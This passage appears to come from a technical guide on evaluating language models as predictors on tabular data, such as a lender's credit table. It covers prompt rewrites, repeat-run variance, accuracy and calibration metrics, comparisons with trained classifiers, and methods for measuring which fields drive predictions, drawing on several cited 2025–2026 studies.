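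The hidden-label test is also an easy test of reading, because one column matches the labels exactly. Checking a statement about a table is harder, because it can require comparing or counting several cells. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) includes this task in a comparison of seven models. Three are ordinary language models: GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The other four are typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On TabFact, a public benchmark, the seven models' accuracy at judging whether a table supported a claim ranged from 78.7% to 89.7%.

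When Zhang and colleagues transposed the tables, so that each line held a column instead of a row, every model's accuracy fell, by between 1.6 and 8.1 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell the most, partly because formatting problems made 8.2% of its answers to the transposed tables unusable. A model can therefore pass the hidden-label test and still misread a table when the question is harder or the layout less familiar.

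### Rewriting the same information

An information-preserving rewrite changes how the prompt looks but not the information in it. The lender could put debt before income, list the applicants in reverse order, rename "missed payments" as "number of payments missed", or write each row as a sentence instead of a list. None of these changes affects whether applicant 17 will repay, so the prediction should stay the same.

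The evaluator has to check that a rewrite preserves the information. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that they could recover the original request from each rewritten one. When they reordered the rows of a table, they left out claims containing words like "first" and "last", because the new order could make a true claim false. Renaming fields requires similar care, since changing "debt" to a code such as "f2" removes the field's meaning as well as its name.

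Before testing any rewrite, the evaluator should send the same prompt at least twice and count how many answers change. Many models generate text partly at random, and turning this off doesn't always make the output repeatable, because some models still pick randomly between equally probable tokens. Suppose reversing the columns changes the labels of 30 of the 200 applicants. The column order clearly matters if only two labels change between identical runs, but if 25 change, the reversal may have had little effect.

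### Rewrites in a simple fitting task

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, tested rewrites on a task with a known rule. They generated artificial cases with ten numbers each. The value to predict was a weighted sum of the ten numbers plus a little random noise. They gave GPT-4o-mini 10, 20 or 500 solved cases in the prompt, or trained it further on 4,000 of them, and asked for predictions on 1,000 new cases. They then repeated this with five changes:

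- new variable names ("First_Variable" instead of "X0");
- a different order of variables;
- 10 decimal places instead of 15;
- JSON, a standard format of name-and-value pairs, instead of sentences;
- the examples in reverse order (or, for the model with further training, a different random order).

Renaming the variables changed the model's average error by 26% to 29% of its original value in one version of the data when the examples were in the prompt. In another version, where the numbers came from a skewed distribution, renaming them changed the error by 82% with ten examples. Reversing the ten examples in the skewed data raised the average error from 0.87 to 1.48. With 500 examples, reversing them raised it by only 2%.

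Further training helped with some rewrites but not others. After this training, in the version without skew, renaming shifted the error by only 2% but switching to JSON shifted it by 24%, compared with 6% to 8% when the examples were in the prompt.

A percentage change in average error can miss a lot, because predictions can move in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. With 20 examples, for instance, reordering the variables shifted the error by only 0.08%. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared individual predictions. They ran every setting a second time without changes and checked whether each rewrite moved the predictions further than the repeat did. It did in nearly every setting, but the evidence was weaker in two, both involving the model with further training.

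Liu and colleagues also tried telling the model that the examples were in no particular order. In the skewed data, this reduced the effect of reversing them from 69% to 44% with 10 examples and from 32% to 15% with 20, but increased it from 2% to 6% with 500. They call the instruction "clearly ineffective", which is too harsh given that it helped in two of the three cases, though it didn't solve the problem.

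The largest effects probably overstate what the lender would see. Ten examples are barely enough to work out ten weights, so the model's predictions were partly guesses, which are easy to shift. With ten examples in the version without skew, its average error was 0.92, compared with 1.53 for always predicting the mean and 0.08 for linear regression fitted to all 4,000 cases. Llama-3-8B, which gave identical answers when rerun, was less sensitive than GPT-4o-mini to most of the changes. None of the five changes shifted Llama's error by more than 10%.

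### Rewrites in table classification

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on a task much closer to the lender's, classifying 3,481 rows from ten public tables. The original prompt described the fields and gave the row's values as a bare list of numbers. Six rewrites of the prompt shuffled the columns, reversed their order, or presented the row as a list of names and values, as sentences, as JSON or as a small formatted table. The table below shows the percentage of decisions that changed.

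| Model | Identical prompt | Columns reversed | JSON | At least one of six rewrites | Most that repeat variation could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7 | 17.5 | 14.7 | 33.8 | 25.3 |
| Clef | 1.6 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 31.7 | 9.0 |
| Kev-27B | 0.6 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 32.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0 | 19.9 | 17.6 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3 | 23.1 | 17.6 | 42.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1 | 15.2 | 17.4 | 31.8 | 6.2 |
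| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4 | 15.1 | 17.5 | 35.5 | 2.4 |

The last column shows why repeat runs matter. Each decision has six chances to change across six rewrites, so even small random variation adds up. If a share p of decisions changes between identical runs, and every run varies independently, then 1 − (1 − p)⁶ of them would change at least once. For GPT-6 Luna this is 57.5%, more than the 42.8% that actually changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that at least a third of every model's row decisions depend on some rewrite, but they ran GPT-6 Luna with random sampling on, and its figure isn't evidence that the rewrites had any effect. For the other six models, the rewrites changed more decisions than repeat variation can explain.

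These changes often don't show up in the overall score. Reversing the columns changed 15.7% of Kev-27B's decisions, but its score (an average that gives each class equal weight) only fell from 55.2 to 54.7. About as many decisions became right as became wrong. At a similar rate, about 31 of the lender's 200 applicants would get a different label because of the column order, while the model's accuracy would look the same.

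Most of the affected decisions are borderline. Of the quarter of decisions in which Clef was least confident, 77.5% changed under at least one rewrite, compared with only 1.4% of the quarter in which it was most confident. An evaluator with reliable probabilities can therefore predict which applicants are likely to get an arbitrary label.

Row order can also change a model's answers. In another task, the models had to find unusual records in batches of 15. Reversing their order changed 27.2% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 11.6% of Qwen3.8-27B's, compared with 1.6% and 2.8% between identical runs. Each record kept its ID, so these changes don't come from matching answers to the wrong record.

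In this task, GPT-6 Luna Decisions also changed 8.4% of its decisions when numbers were shown to three decimal places instead of two, though it never changed an answer between identical runs. The extra digit adds a little information, so this isn't only a change in formatting, but the model's overall score barely changed. Garnelo and Czarnecki measured only accuracy in their rounding test, so they could have missed changes like these.

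### Rewording the question

The evaluator can rewrite the instructions in the same way, since they are also part of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the possible answers, renamed them "A" and "B", or replaced them with synonyms. These edits changed 14% to 30% of the row decisions of Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and at most 8% of those of Jev, Clef and Kev-27B. Reversing the order could not affect Clef, because its software sorts the answers before the model receives them.

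GPT-6 Luna Decisions changed 22.7% of its row decisions when the answers were listed in reverse order. Across the tasks, at least 92% of these changes were to the answer that now came first. With a model like this, the lender could turn down more applicants by writing "default or repay" instead of "repay or default".

Rewording can also cause format errors that look like changed decisions. When asked for yes or no, Llama-3.3-70B often wrote "Yes." with a capital letter and a full stop. The strict parser rejected these answers, so 54.8% of its outputs were invalid, and each one counted as a changed decision. Once the parser ignored capitals and the final full stop, only 13.0% of the decisions had changed. An evaluator should therefore report invalid answers separately from answers that switch between valid labels.

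### Consistent answers that are still wrong

A model that answers "repay" for everyone never changes its answer, so consistency is informative only if the model also responds to changes that matter. Zhang and colleagues tested for this response by attaching field names to the wrong values, as if the lender had labelled the debt column "income". GPT-6 Luna changed 38.5% of its row decisions, and its score fell from 62.5 to 46.2.

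Qwen3.8-27B changed only 12.2% of its decisions when given the wrong field names. It changed 20.4% when the names were correct but the columns were reordered, which should have made no difference. But its score fell from 52.2 to 44.1 with the wrong names, and was 52.5 with the reordered columns. To tell whether a model is using the field names, an evaluator therefore needs to check accuracy as well as the number of changed decisions.

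A model may pass all the tests of format, reading and rewriting and still predict badly, for instance by consistently treating missed payments as a sign that the applicant will repay. In the row classification task, between 9% and 23% of each model's decisions were wrong and stayed the same under all six rewrites of the table. More rewrites of the same kind would be unlikely to expose many of these errors, and the evaluator needs the true outcomes to find them.

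Passing also doesn't show that the model uses what it can read, since it could report every applicant's debt correctly and still predict from postcode alone.

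## Measuring how well it predicts

A prediction score depends on choices the evaluator makes before seeing any results. The evaluator decides, in order, how to split the data, whether to put labelled examples in the prompt, which metric to use, which simple predictors to compare the model with, and how to estimate the uncertainty.

### Splitting the data

The lender may need some of its 200 applicants as examples for the prompt, some for comparing wordings, and the rest for the final test. These groups must not overlap. If the lender tries ten prompts on the test applicants and reports the best score, that score will be too high, because the winning prompt won partly by happening to suit those applicants. A reasonable split would be 20 applicants for examples, 40 for choosing the prompt and 140 for the test, with the same share of defaulters in each group.

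When the system will predict future outcomes, the test rows should also be more recent than the others. With a random split, the lender's examples could reveal how applicants fared during the same recession that affected the test applicants. The lender won't have that information when it makes real decisions. *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026) splits Visa's card transactions by date.

Cross-validation lets an evaluator test predictions for every row of a small table. The evaluator divides the table into five parts and tests on each part in turn, taking examples from the other four. Garnelo and Czarnecki did this with five different divisions, which gave them 25 test results per table. These results aren't independent, since they come from the same rows.

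Zero-shot and few-shot predictions should cover the same test rows. Otherwise, a gain that seems to come from the examples may just mean that the few-shot rows were easier.

### Accuracy and the majority-class baseline

The majority-class baseline, which always predicts the most common label, is right for 80% of the lender's applicants. A model with 80% accuracy is therefore no more accurate than the baseline here, though the same accuracy would be well above the 50% baseline on a table with equal numbers of defaulters and repayers.

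Suppose 40 of 200 applicants defaulted, and a model labels 30 applicants "default", 20 of them correctly. It gets 170 labels right, or 85%. Its precision for "default" (the share of flagged applicants who defaulted) is 20 ÷ 30 = 0.667, and its recall (the share of defaulters it flagged) is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.571 here. The same calculation for "repay" gives 0.909. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.740.

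A model that gives everyone the same label gets a low macro-F1. If that label is right for a share *a* of the rows, its precision is *a* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2*a* ÷ (1 + *a*). With two classes, the other label's F1 is 0, so macro-F1, the average of the two, is *a* ÷ (1 + *a*), or 0.444 for the lender.

Accuracy can also make a useful model look bad. A model that flags 70 applicants, including 32 of the 40 defaulters, gets 77% of the labels right, which is below the baseline. But it finds 12 more defaulters than the model with 85% accuracy, and the lender might prefer it if a default costs far more than turning away a good customer.

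Macro-F1 gives each class equal weight, so if the table has only five defaulters, one lucky guess can change the score a lot. It also makes the majority-class baseline too easy to beat. Labelling a random 20% of applicants "default" scores about 0.5, more than the 0.444 for always answering "repay". An evaluator who reports macro-F1 should also include a random baseline.

### Rankings and probabilities

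A model that returns probabilities also ranks the applicants, and the evaluator can score this ranking without choosing a threshold. To compute the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), the evaluator sorts applicants from most to least risky, moves a cutoff down the list, and plots precision against recall at each point. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of defaulters for a random one. An area of 0.35 is therefore a modest result for the lender but would be excellent if one applicant in a thousand defaulted, so PR-AUC is a poor way to compare performance on different tables.

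AUROC, another common measure, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Random guessing gives 0.5 no matter how rare defaults are, but a high AUROC can be misleading when they are very rare. If 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and the model ranks each above 99% of the honest ones, AUROC is about 0.99. But catching all ten means also flagging about 100 honest payments, so roughly nine in ten alarms are false.

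Both measures depend only on the order of the probabilities, not their values. Calibration is how well the probabilities match how often things happen. For example, of the applicants given a 35% chance of repaying, about 35% should repay. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model can have a low ECE without being useful. On the lender's table, a model that gives every applicant an 80% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish between applicants.

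### How much a small test can establish

The model that got 170 of 200 labels right has an accuracy of 85%, with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) = 0.025. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 90%, so the interval almost reaches the baseline.

Comparing the model and the baseline row by row is more precise. They disagree only about the 30 applicants the model flagged, and the model is right about 20 of them. If neither were really better, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time. The model's lead of five percentage points on 200 applicants could therefore easily be luck.

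Results also vary with who runs the test. In *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026), 126 graduate students used the same notebook to test small language models on 18 business tables. Between 16 and 29 students ran each test. The standard deviation of their error was typically 15% of its mean, so if one student measured an error of 0.25, another could easily measure 0.21 or 0.29. An interval based on the number of rows does not account for this variation.

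### Prediction results in STaDS

For each table, Li and colleagues report the best result among their language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on nine tables without examples and on eight with them.

| Table | Zero-shot accuracy | Zero-shot macro-F1 | Few-shot accuracy | Few-shot macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.737 | 0.708 |
| Breast cancer | 0.729 | 0.524 | 0.732 | 0.525 |
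| Car evaluation | 0.419 | 0.243 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| COMPAS (criminal risk) | 0.816 | 0.810 | 0.716 | 0.714 |
| Congressional votes | 0.534 | 0.348 | 0.638 | 0.636 |
| Synthetic | 0.550 | 0.448 | 0.880 | 0.873 |
| German credit | 0.660 | 0.616 | 0.889 | 0.862 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.830 | 0.832 | 0.917 | 0.916 |
| Heart disease | 0.640 | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.697 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.885 | 0.883 |
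| Iris | 0.787 | 0.787 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MONK-1 | 0.620 | 0.613 | 0.759 | 0.758 |
| MONK-2 | 0.674 | 0.409 | 0.713 | 0.601 |
| MONK-3 | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.644 | 0.642 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.758 | 0.784 | 0.820 | 0.814 |

This summary has no column for the majority-class baseline, and some of the results look much weaker next to it. On MONK-2, the best zero-shot result, from a small version of DeepSeek, is an accuracy of 0.674 and a macro-F1 of 0.409. MONK-2 is an artificial table of all 432 combinations of six fields, and the label is 1 when exactly two fields have their first value. This is true of 142 rows, so always answering 0 is right for the other 290, or 67.1%. The published accuracy corresponds to 291 correct rows. A model that correctly answered 1 for one row and answered 0 for all the others would have the published accuracy and macro-F1. So the result is no evidence that the model's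 predictions reflected the rule at all.

The zero-shot result for congressional votes matches the formula, since 0.534 ÷ 1.534 = 0.348. On the breast cancer data, the best few-shot model classified only one more patient correctly than Gemma-1B, which gave every patient the same label. The best zero-shot result on those data came from GPT-4.1-mini, which returned about 2,050 labels for 277 patients.

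Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better on COMPAS, scoring 0.816 without examples, while models that gave everyone the same label scored 0.500. Giving everyone the same label therefore can't explain its lead, though contamination could explain some of it.

Some of the accuracy and macro-F1 pairs in the table can't both be right under the standard definitions. With two classes and one valid label per row, macro-F1 is never higher than accuracy, but in the zero-shot columns it is higher for Pima, MONK-3 and Give Me Some Credit. One possible reason is that missing labels count as errors in accuracy but are left out of macro-F1.

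### What the few-shot gain means

The best penalised accuracy on each table, which subtracts points for format errors, was on average 0.15 higher with examples than without them across the 15 tables. Li and colleagues call this an upper-bound view. They pick the best model for each table after seeing the results, but the lender would have to choose a model in advance, and no single model reaches all of these scores.

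Part of the 0.15 gain comes from better formatting. The average gain in plain accuracy in the table above is 0.11. With examples, the best accuracy on COMPAS fell by 0.1, but the best penalised accuracy rose from 0.571 to 0.697 because Gemini's answers were much closer to the right length.

Picking the best of nine models also inflates scores more when the test is small, and the few-shot tests were smaller. Every few-shot accuracy on the Adult table is a multiple of 1/19, which suggests a test of 19 people, compared with about 100 in the zero-shot test. If nine models guessed at random between two equally common labels, the best would score about 57% on average with 100 people and 67% with 19. The best score could therefore rise by about ten percentage points from zero-shot to few-shot even if the examples made no difference.

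Gemini's few-shot accuracy on Adult was 0.737, or 14 of 19 people, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.88. Three other models each gave all 19 people the same label and got 11 right. Examples probably help on some tables, such as the synthetic one, where the best accuracy rose from 0.550 to 0.880. But the average gain of 0.15 is too uncertain to use to estimate how much the lender would gain by adding examples to its own prompt.

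### Moving the classes apart

Language models might predict badly because the classes in real tables overlap. Many applicants who default look just like applicants who repay. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested this explanation by moving the classes apart and comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with eight standard classifiers:

- nearest neighbours in three versions, which predict from the 1, 5 or 10 most similar labelled rows;
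- logistic regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the fields;
- random forest, AdaBoost and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees;
- a Gaussian process classifier, which makes similar predictions for similar rows.

Claude received the labelled rows and the test rows as text files and had to label the whole test set in one response, without tools. If it returned the wrong number of labels, the researchers asked again, up to ten attempts in total. Claude's scores therefore measure only its predictions, unlike penalised accuracy in STaDS.

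To average over tables of differing difficulty, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 is the majority-class baseline and 1 is the best of the eight classifiers on the unmodified table:

normalised score = (accuracy − majority-class accuracy) ÷ (best classifier's accuracy − majority-class accuracy)

On the 11 unmodified tables, Claude averaged 0.42.

For the separation test, they found the average position of each of two classes and moved every row of one class along the line through both averages. In the lender's data, this would mean adding one fixed amount to every defaulter's debt, another to their missed payments, and so on. They did this in five steps, from step 1, where the two averages coincided, to step 5, where the classes no longer overlapped along the line.

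All nine methods improved as the classes moved apart, but Claude improved the least. Its normalised score rose by 0.089 per step, compared with 0.368 for logistic regression. At full separation, the classifiers succeeded, while Claude got only about 40% of the way from the baseline to full accuracy.

Overlap is therefore not the main reason Claude does badly. But the line between the averages depends on all the columns, and the gap between the classes might not be visible in any single column. Claude may have to combine many columns to find it, so this result may be another sign of the difficulty that the next experiment measures.

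### Adding columns

Garnelo and Czarnecki also used their experiment with randomly mixed columns to measure how fast each method's score changes as a table gets wider. The experiment's 31 datasets are 11 benchmark tables and 20 artificial tasks with two columns each. They turned a 60-column table, for example, into tables with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60 mixed columns, drawing new random weights each time. All nine methods received the same mixed columns and splits.

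Once there are as many mixtures as original columns, a method could in principle undo the mixing completely, so more columns should help, or at least not hurt.

The eight classifiers' normalised scores rose by between 0.000 and 0.012 per added column, while Claude's fell by 0.009.

On average, Claude's score clearly falls as the number of columns rises. The correlation is only −0.21, though, so the number of columns accounts for about 4% of the variation and is little help in predicting any single score.

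The units of the original columns could also matter, because Claude received the columns without rescaling. In the lender's table, income and debt run to tens of thousands and missed payments are usually below five, so income and debt would dominate every mixture. Missed payments would show up only as small differences between large numbers. Logistic regression can recover this information by subtraction, which is much harder for a model that only reads the numbers.

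The artificial tasks answer this objection well. Their two original columns have similar ranges, but Claude's score still fell quickly when the researchers spread them over more columns. This is the strongest evidence that the number of columns is itself a problem for Claude.

Garnelo and Czarnecki tested a Qwen model only on the original two-column tasks, so they showed the drop in performance with added columns only for Claude Opus 4.6, which answered once and without tools. A newer model might do better, and a model that can run code could fit a classifier instead of predicting from the text.

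### Comparisons with trained models in 2026

Three studies from 2026 compare language models with models fitted to labelled rows, under very different conditions. Some of their comparisons include tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and predict from the labelled rows a user supplies, without further fitting.

| | Ding | Zhang and colleagues | Dou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
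| Language models | GPT-4.1 nano and mini | Three ordinary models and four that return probabilities for fixed answers | Llama 3.2 1B with further training; frontier models without it |
| Labelled rows for the language models | None or 5 in the main test | From none to as many as fit in the prompt | Billions for Llama; none for the frontier models |
| Competitors | Six families of standard models | Eight classifiers and the foundation model TabPFN-3.5 | Visa's own model, five other trained models and four foundation models |
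| Test data | Up to 100 rows from each of 18 public tables | 3,481 rows from ten public tables | Recent Visa transactions |

Ding asks how many labelled rows a trained model needs before it beats a language model. The error of a trained model usually falls along a curve of the form *aN*^(−*b*) + *c*, where *N* is the number of training rows and *c* is the error it approaches with unlimited data. The language model's error, *e*, doesn't depend on *N*. The two are equal at the crossover point:

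*N*\* = (*a* ÷ (*e* − *c*))^(1/*b*)

If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5, *c* is 0.15 and the language model's error is 0.25, the crossover is at (1 ÷ 0.1)² = 100 rows.

The study estimated how many labels a trained model needs to outperform the language model, for 70 combinations of a table and a trained model. For each table, it used the best of eight language-model set-ups, picked after seeing the test results, which favours the language model. Even so, the trained model outperformed the language model in 86% of combinations with no more labels than the table contained, and in 40% at the smallest training size tested. Gradient boosting did so within the available data on every table except an artificial one about employees leaving their jobs.

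Among cases where the crossover fell between the smallest and largest training sizes, the median crossover was at 5.9% of the training data. This is about 14 rows for the smallest table in the study and 2,500 for the largest, so the percentage is little help to a lender deciding how many labels to collect. Ding's advice to collect "a few hundred labels" is sensible for many tables, but it isn't a threshold the study found.

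Adding more examples to the prompt didn't close the gap. Going from no examples to five reduced the error by a median of 0.062, but going from five to 20 barely changed it. On a typical task with a numerical outcome, GPT-4.1 nano also did worse than always predicting the mean. These are small, cheap models, so the results may not hold for stronger ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models and found a similar pattern. Without examples, the best language model on row classification, GPT-6 Luna, averaged 62.5% macro-F1. LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, reached 80.0% when fitted to all the training rows. With about 64 or more labelled rows, TabPFN-3.5 and models fitted to the same rows matched or beat every language model. The language models therefore had an advantage only with very few labels, and contamination may account for some of it because the tables are public.

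Language models did better at finding unusual records. Kev-27B, one of the models that return probabilities, had an average AUROC of 81.2%, compared with 78.8% for the best detector fitted to normal records. The prompt described the data and gave summary statistics for the normal records, so Kev-27B could use the meaning of the fields as well as their values.

### A language model trained on billions of transactions

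Dou and colleagues show that a language model can compete with trained models if it also gets enough training. They trained a small Llama model on billions of labelled card transactions to predict a rare outcome that Visa doesn't disclose. The main metric is recall at a threshold that allows only a fixed share of false alarms. Llama found 38.3% of the positive cases, Visa's production model found 37.5%, and a combination of the two found 45.9%. The combined result matters more than Llama's small lead because it suggests the two models catch different cases.

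The next best trained model found only 11.8%, but some of the competing models had worse inputs. XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, found 6.5%. It received merchants and other categories as ID numbers, which it treated as quantities, while Llama received merchants' names as text. This is a serious disadvantage when there are more than 50 million merchants. The foundation models found between 3.2% and 6.1%, but had only 800,000 labelled transactions. Visa's own model is the fairest comparison.

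Frontier language models without this training found 0.00% of the positive cases in a sample of 10,000 transactions. This is a clear failure for Visa's purposes, but the models' scores could still reflect some useful information from the fields. Newer models generally did better on overall measures of classification. A model might find no positive cases because it gives the same top score to many transactions, so that any threshold that catches one positive case may produce too many false alarms. The sample may also have contained very few positive cases.

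Without such training, a language model may add very little to a trained model. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) compared Qwen 2.5 7B with XGBoost on 300 hospital admissions, half of them from patients with acute kidney injury. With four examples in its prompt, Qwen was right about only nine patients whom XGBoost got wrong, while XGBoost was right about 51 whom Qwen got wrong.

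The lender's choice depends mostly on how many applicants' outcomes it knows. If it knows none or a few dozen, a language model may be the best option. If it knows 200, a classifier or a tabular foundation model will probably do at least as well, and the lender should test one on the same applicants.

### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence, such as "0.9 confident", may be unrelated to its accuracy, so it needs testing too. Dasula and colleagues asked Qwen for a label and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each patient, using four versions of the prompt. Two versions included the five fields that most influenced XGBoost's prediction for that patient and the direction of each effect.

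| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 49.0% | 0.856 | 0.366 |
| No examples, XGBoost's main fields | 52.0% | 0.856 | 0.336 |
| Four examples | 68.3% | 0.937 | 0.254 |
| Four examples, XGBoost's main fields | 75.3% | 0.939 | 0.202 |

Adding XGBoost's evidence to the prompt with examples raised accuracy by seven percentage points and left confidence almost unchanged. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.366 to 0.202 only because accuracy rose toward confidence, which was high and nearly constant. In the first row, ECE equals confidence minus accuracy (0.856 − 0.490).

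Without examples or XGBoost's evidence, Qwen identified none of the patients with kidney injury. It seems to have predicted "no" for everyone, with an average confidence of 0.856.

Confidence was also a poor guide to which individual patients the model got right. With four examples, its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.533, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 300 patients. Dasula and colleagues conclude that stated confidence carries "zero information about correctness" on clinical tables. This is fair for Qwen in this test but too broad as a general claim, because they tested one small model on one task.

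They also trained a second model to estimate whether Qwen was right, using signals such as XGBoost's confidence and how much the two models differed on which fields mattered. The version with the lowest ECE, 0.043, was well calibrated but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.551. Another version, with an ECE of 0.080 and an AUROC of 0.710, is more useful. It correctly predicted whether Qwen was right for 77% of patients, compared with 68% for assuming Qwen was always right. However, it needs labelled patient data and a trained XGBoost model, and a hospital that has both could use XGBoost instead, which was right 82% of the time.

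### Other sources of confidence

Token probabilities can replace stated confidence. Dou and colleagues take the probabilities Llama assigns to "0" and "1", rescale them to add up to 1, and then calibrate the result. Calibration is necessary because the training data contained a far higher proportion of positive cases than real transactions do, which tends to make the raw probabilities too high.

Agreement among repeated answers is another substitute. Zhang and colleagues asked the same question ten times, used the share of answers that agreed as the confidence, and compared this with the confidence the model stated. For each measure, they took the quarter of row decisions in which the model was most confident and counted how many changed when they rewrote the table without changing its information. For Qwen3.8-27B, 23.4% changed with stated confidence and 2.6% with agreement. Agreement helped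 much less for GPT-6 Luna (22.5% with stated confidence and 20.2% with agreement) and did not help for Llama-3.3-70B (26.8% with both).

This comparison measures only whether confident answers are stable. To check calibration, the lender needs outcomes, and many more of them than it needs to measure accuracy. If 20 applicants have a stated chance of repaying near 0.35 and the model is perfectly calibrated, the share who repay could easily range from about 15% to 55%.

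## Measuring which fields the predictions depend on

Two models can each label 170 of a lender's 200 applicants correctly, one by relying on missed payments and the other on postcode. Their accuracy is the same, so to tell them apart the evaluator has to edit the table and see which predictions change. The four main methods are removing a field from every row, changing one value in one row, shuffling a column, and calculating Shapley values, which average a field's effect over many combinations of fields. These methods can rank the same fields differently because each measures a different effect.

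### Removing a field from every row

In STaDS, Li and colleagues measure reliance by ablation, deleting one field from every row and rerunning the model. The "leave-any-out" score for field *j* is:

Δ*ⱼ* = performance with all fields − performance without field *j*

Performance can be accuracy or macro-F1. If the lender's model is 85% accurate with all five fields and 79% accurate without missed payments, the score for missed payments is 0.06. The score measures how much the model's performance depends on having that field at all.

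With *M* fields, the evaluator needs *M* + 1 runs over the table. For the lender, this means six runs, or 1,200 calls with one applicant per prompt.

The evaluator should also delete the field from any labelled examples and from the glossary. If the glossary still describes missed payments, the model may treat the field as missing data, which could affect its answer. It's unclear how STaDS handles this, because the prompt printed in the paper for the ablation runs is a copy of the one used to have the model rank the fields.

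### Accuracy loss and flip rate

Suppose removing postcode flips 20 of 100 predictions, 10 from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. Accuracy does not change, but the flip rate is 20%. A lender deciding whether to keep collecting postcodes may care most about accuracy, but one worried that the model discriminates by neighbourhood needs the flip rate.

Accuracy loss is especially misleading when a field makes the model less accurate. If removing postcode corrects 15 of 100 predictions and makes five others wrong, accuracy rises by 0.10, so the leave-any-out score is −0.10. STaDS treats a larger score as stronger reliance, so it would rank postcode below a field that the model ignores, which scores zero. The flip rate avoids this problem because it counts both kinds of change.

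Accuracy changes are also noisy. Each row contributes +1 if its prediction goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. If a share *f* of the rows contributes +1 or −1 and the average is Δ, the standard error of Δ over *n* rows is:

√((*f* − Δ²) ÷ *n*)

In the first postcode example, the standard error is √(0.20 ÷ 100), or about 0.045. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy change runs from about −0.09 to +0.09, so a difference of 0.01 between two fields can't establish which one matters more. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 8,000 rows.

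The share of labels that change between identical runs sets a floor for the flip rate, as it does for rewrites of the prompt. Deleting a field also shortens the prompt and moves the other fields, and these changes alone can flip predictions. To estimate this effect, the evaluator can add a meaningless column, such as a random record number, and measure how many predictions flip when it is deleted.

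The STaDS results on Adult, the census table, show why these checks matter. Li and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the leave-any-out scores across the table's 14 fields was 0.00 for Llama3-8B and 0.01 for both GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral-7B. In a test of 100 people, one changed prediction moves accuracy by 0.01. Even if removing a field flips only two predicted labels, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 0.014, so a ranking of the 14 fields based on such small differences is mostly noise.

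A large spread isn't necessarily evidence that a model relies on particular fields either. DeepSeek-Llama-8B had the largest spread, 0.24, but it gave everyone the same label when all the fields were present, both with and without examples. Li and colleagues conclude that its decisions depend on a small set of fields, but formatting may explain the spread. Without examples, the model returned about 400 labels for 100 people, and its accuracy would have fallen from 0.5 to 0 in any run where it returned no usable labels. The evaluator should therefore check the output format in every ablation run.

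### Changing one value in one row

A lender may want to know what would have changed the decision about applicant 17. The evaluator changes one value, such as reducing the debt from 18,500 to 9,000, and runs the same prompt again. If *p* is the predicted chance of repaying, the effect is:

effect = *p*(row with the new value) − *p*(original row)

If the model returns only labels, the evaluator records whether the label changes. Each edit takes one extra call, so testing three new values for each of five fields takes 16 calls per applicant, including the original prediction, or 3,200 for all 200 applicants.

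The result depends on the size of the edit. Reducing the debt by 100 may change nothing, while clearing it changes the label. To compare fields with different units, the evaluator can make edits of similar size to each, such as moving every applicant from the field's 25th percentile to its 75th.

Averages can also hide large effects. If an edit raises the predicted chance by 0.2 for half of the applicants and lowers it by 0.2 for the rest, the average effect is zero. The evaluator should therefore report the average absolute change alongside the signed average.

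### Shuffling a column

Shuffling redistributes a column's values among the rows at random. Applicant 17 might get applicant 80's missed payments, while applicant 80 gets someone else's. The column keeps exactly the same mix of values, but they no longer tell the model anything about the person in that row. The loss for field *j* is:

loss*ⱼ* = original accuracy − average accuracy over several shuffles of column *j*

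Shuffling a field's values among applicants measures how much the model's accuracy depends on each applicant having their own value for that field. The evaluator can calculate a flip rate from the same runs. With five shuffles of each of the lender's five fields, the test takes 5,200 calls, including the original predictions.

Shuffling keeps every row complete, so the prompt has its usual length and format. But many rows may not change. If 80% of applicants have a "yes" in some column and 20% have a "no", a random shuffle changes the value for only about 32% of them. A flip rate of 16% over all applicants would then mean that about half of the applicants whose value changed got a new label.

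In a few-shot test, the evaluator should normally shuffle only the test rows. Shuffling the examples too would change what the model can learn from them, as well as the information it has about each new applicant.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value divides a prediction among the fields. Imagine revealing applicant 17's fields to the model one at a time and recording how much each one changes the prediction. The change depends on which fields the model already has, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

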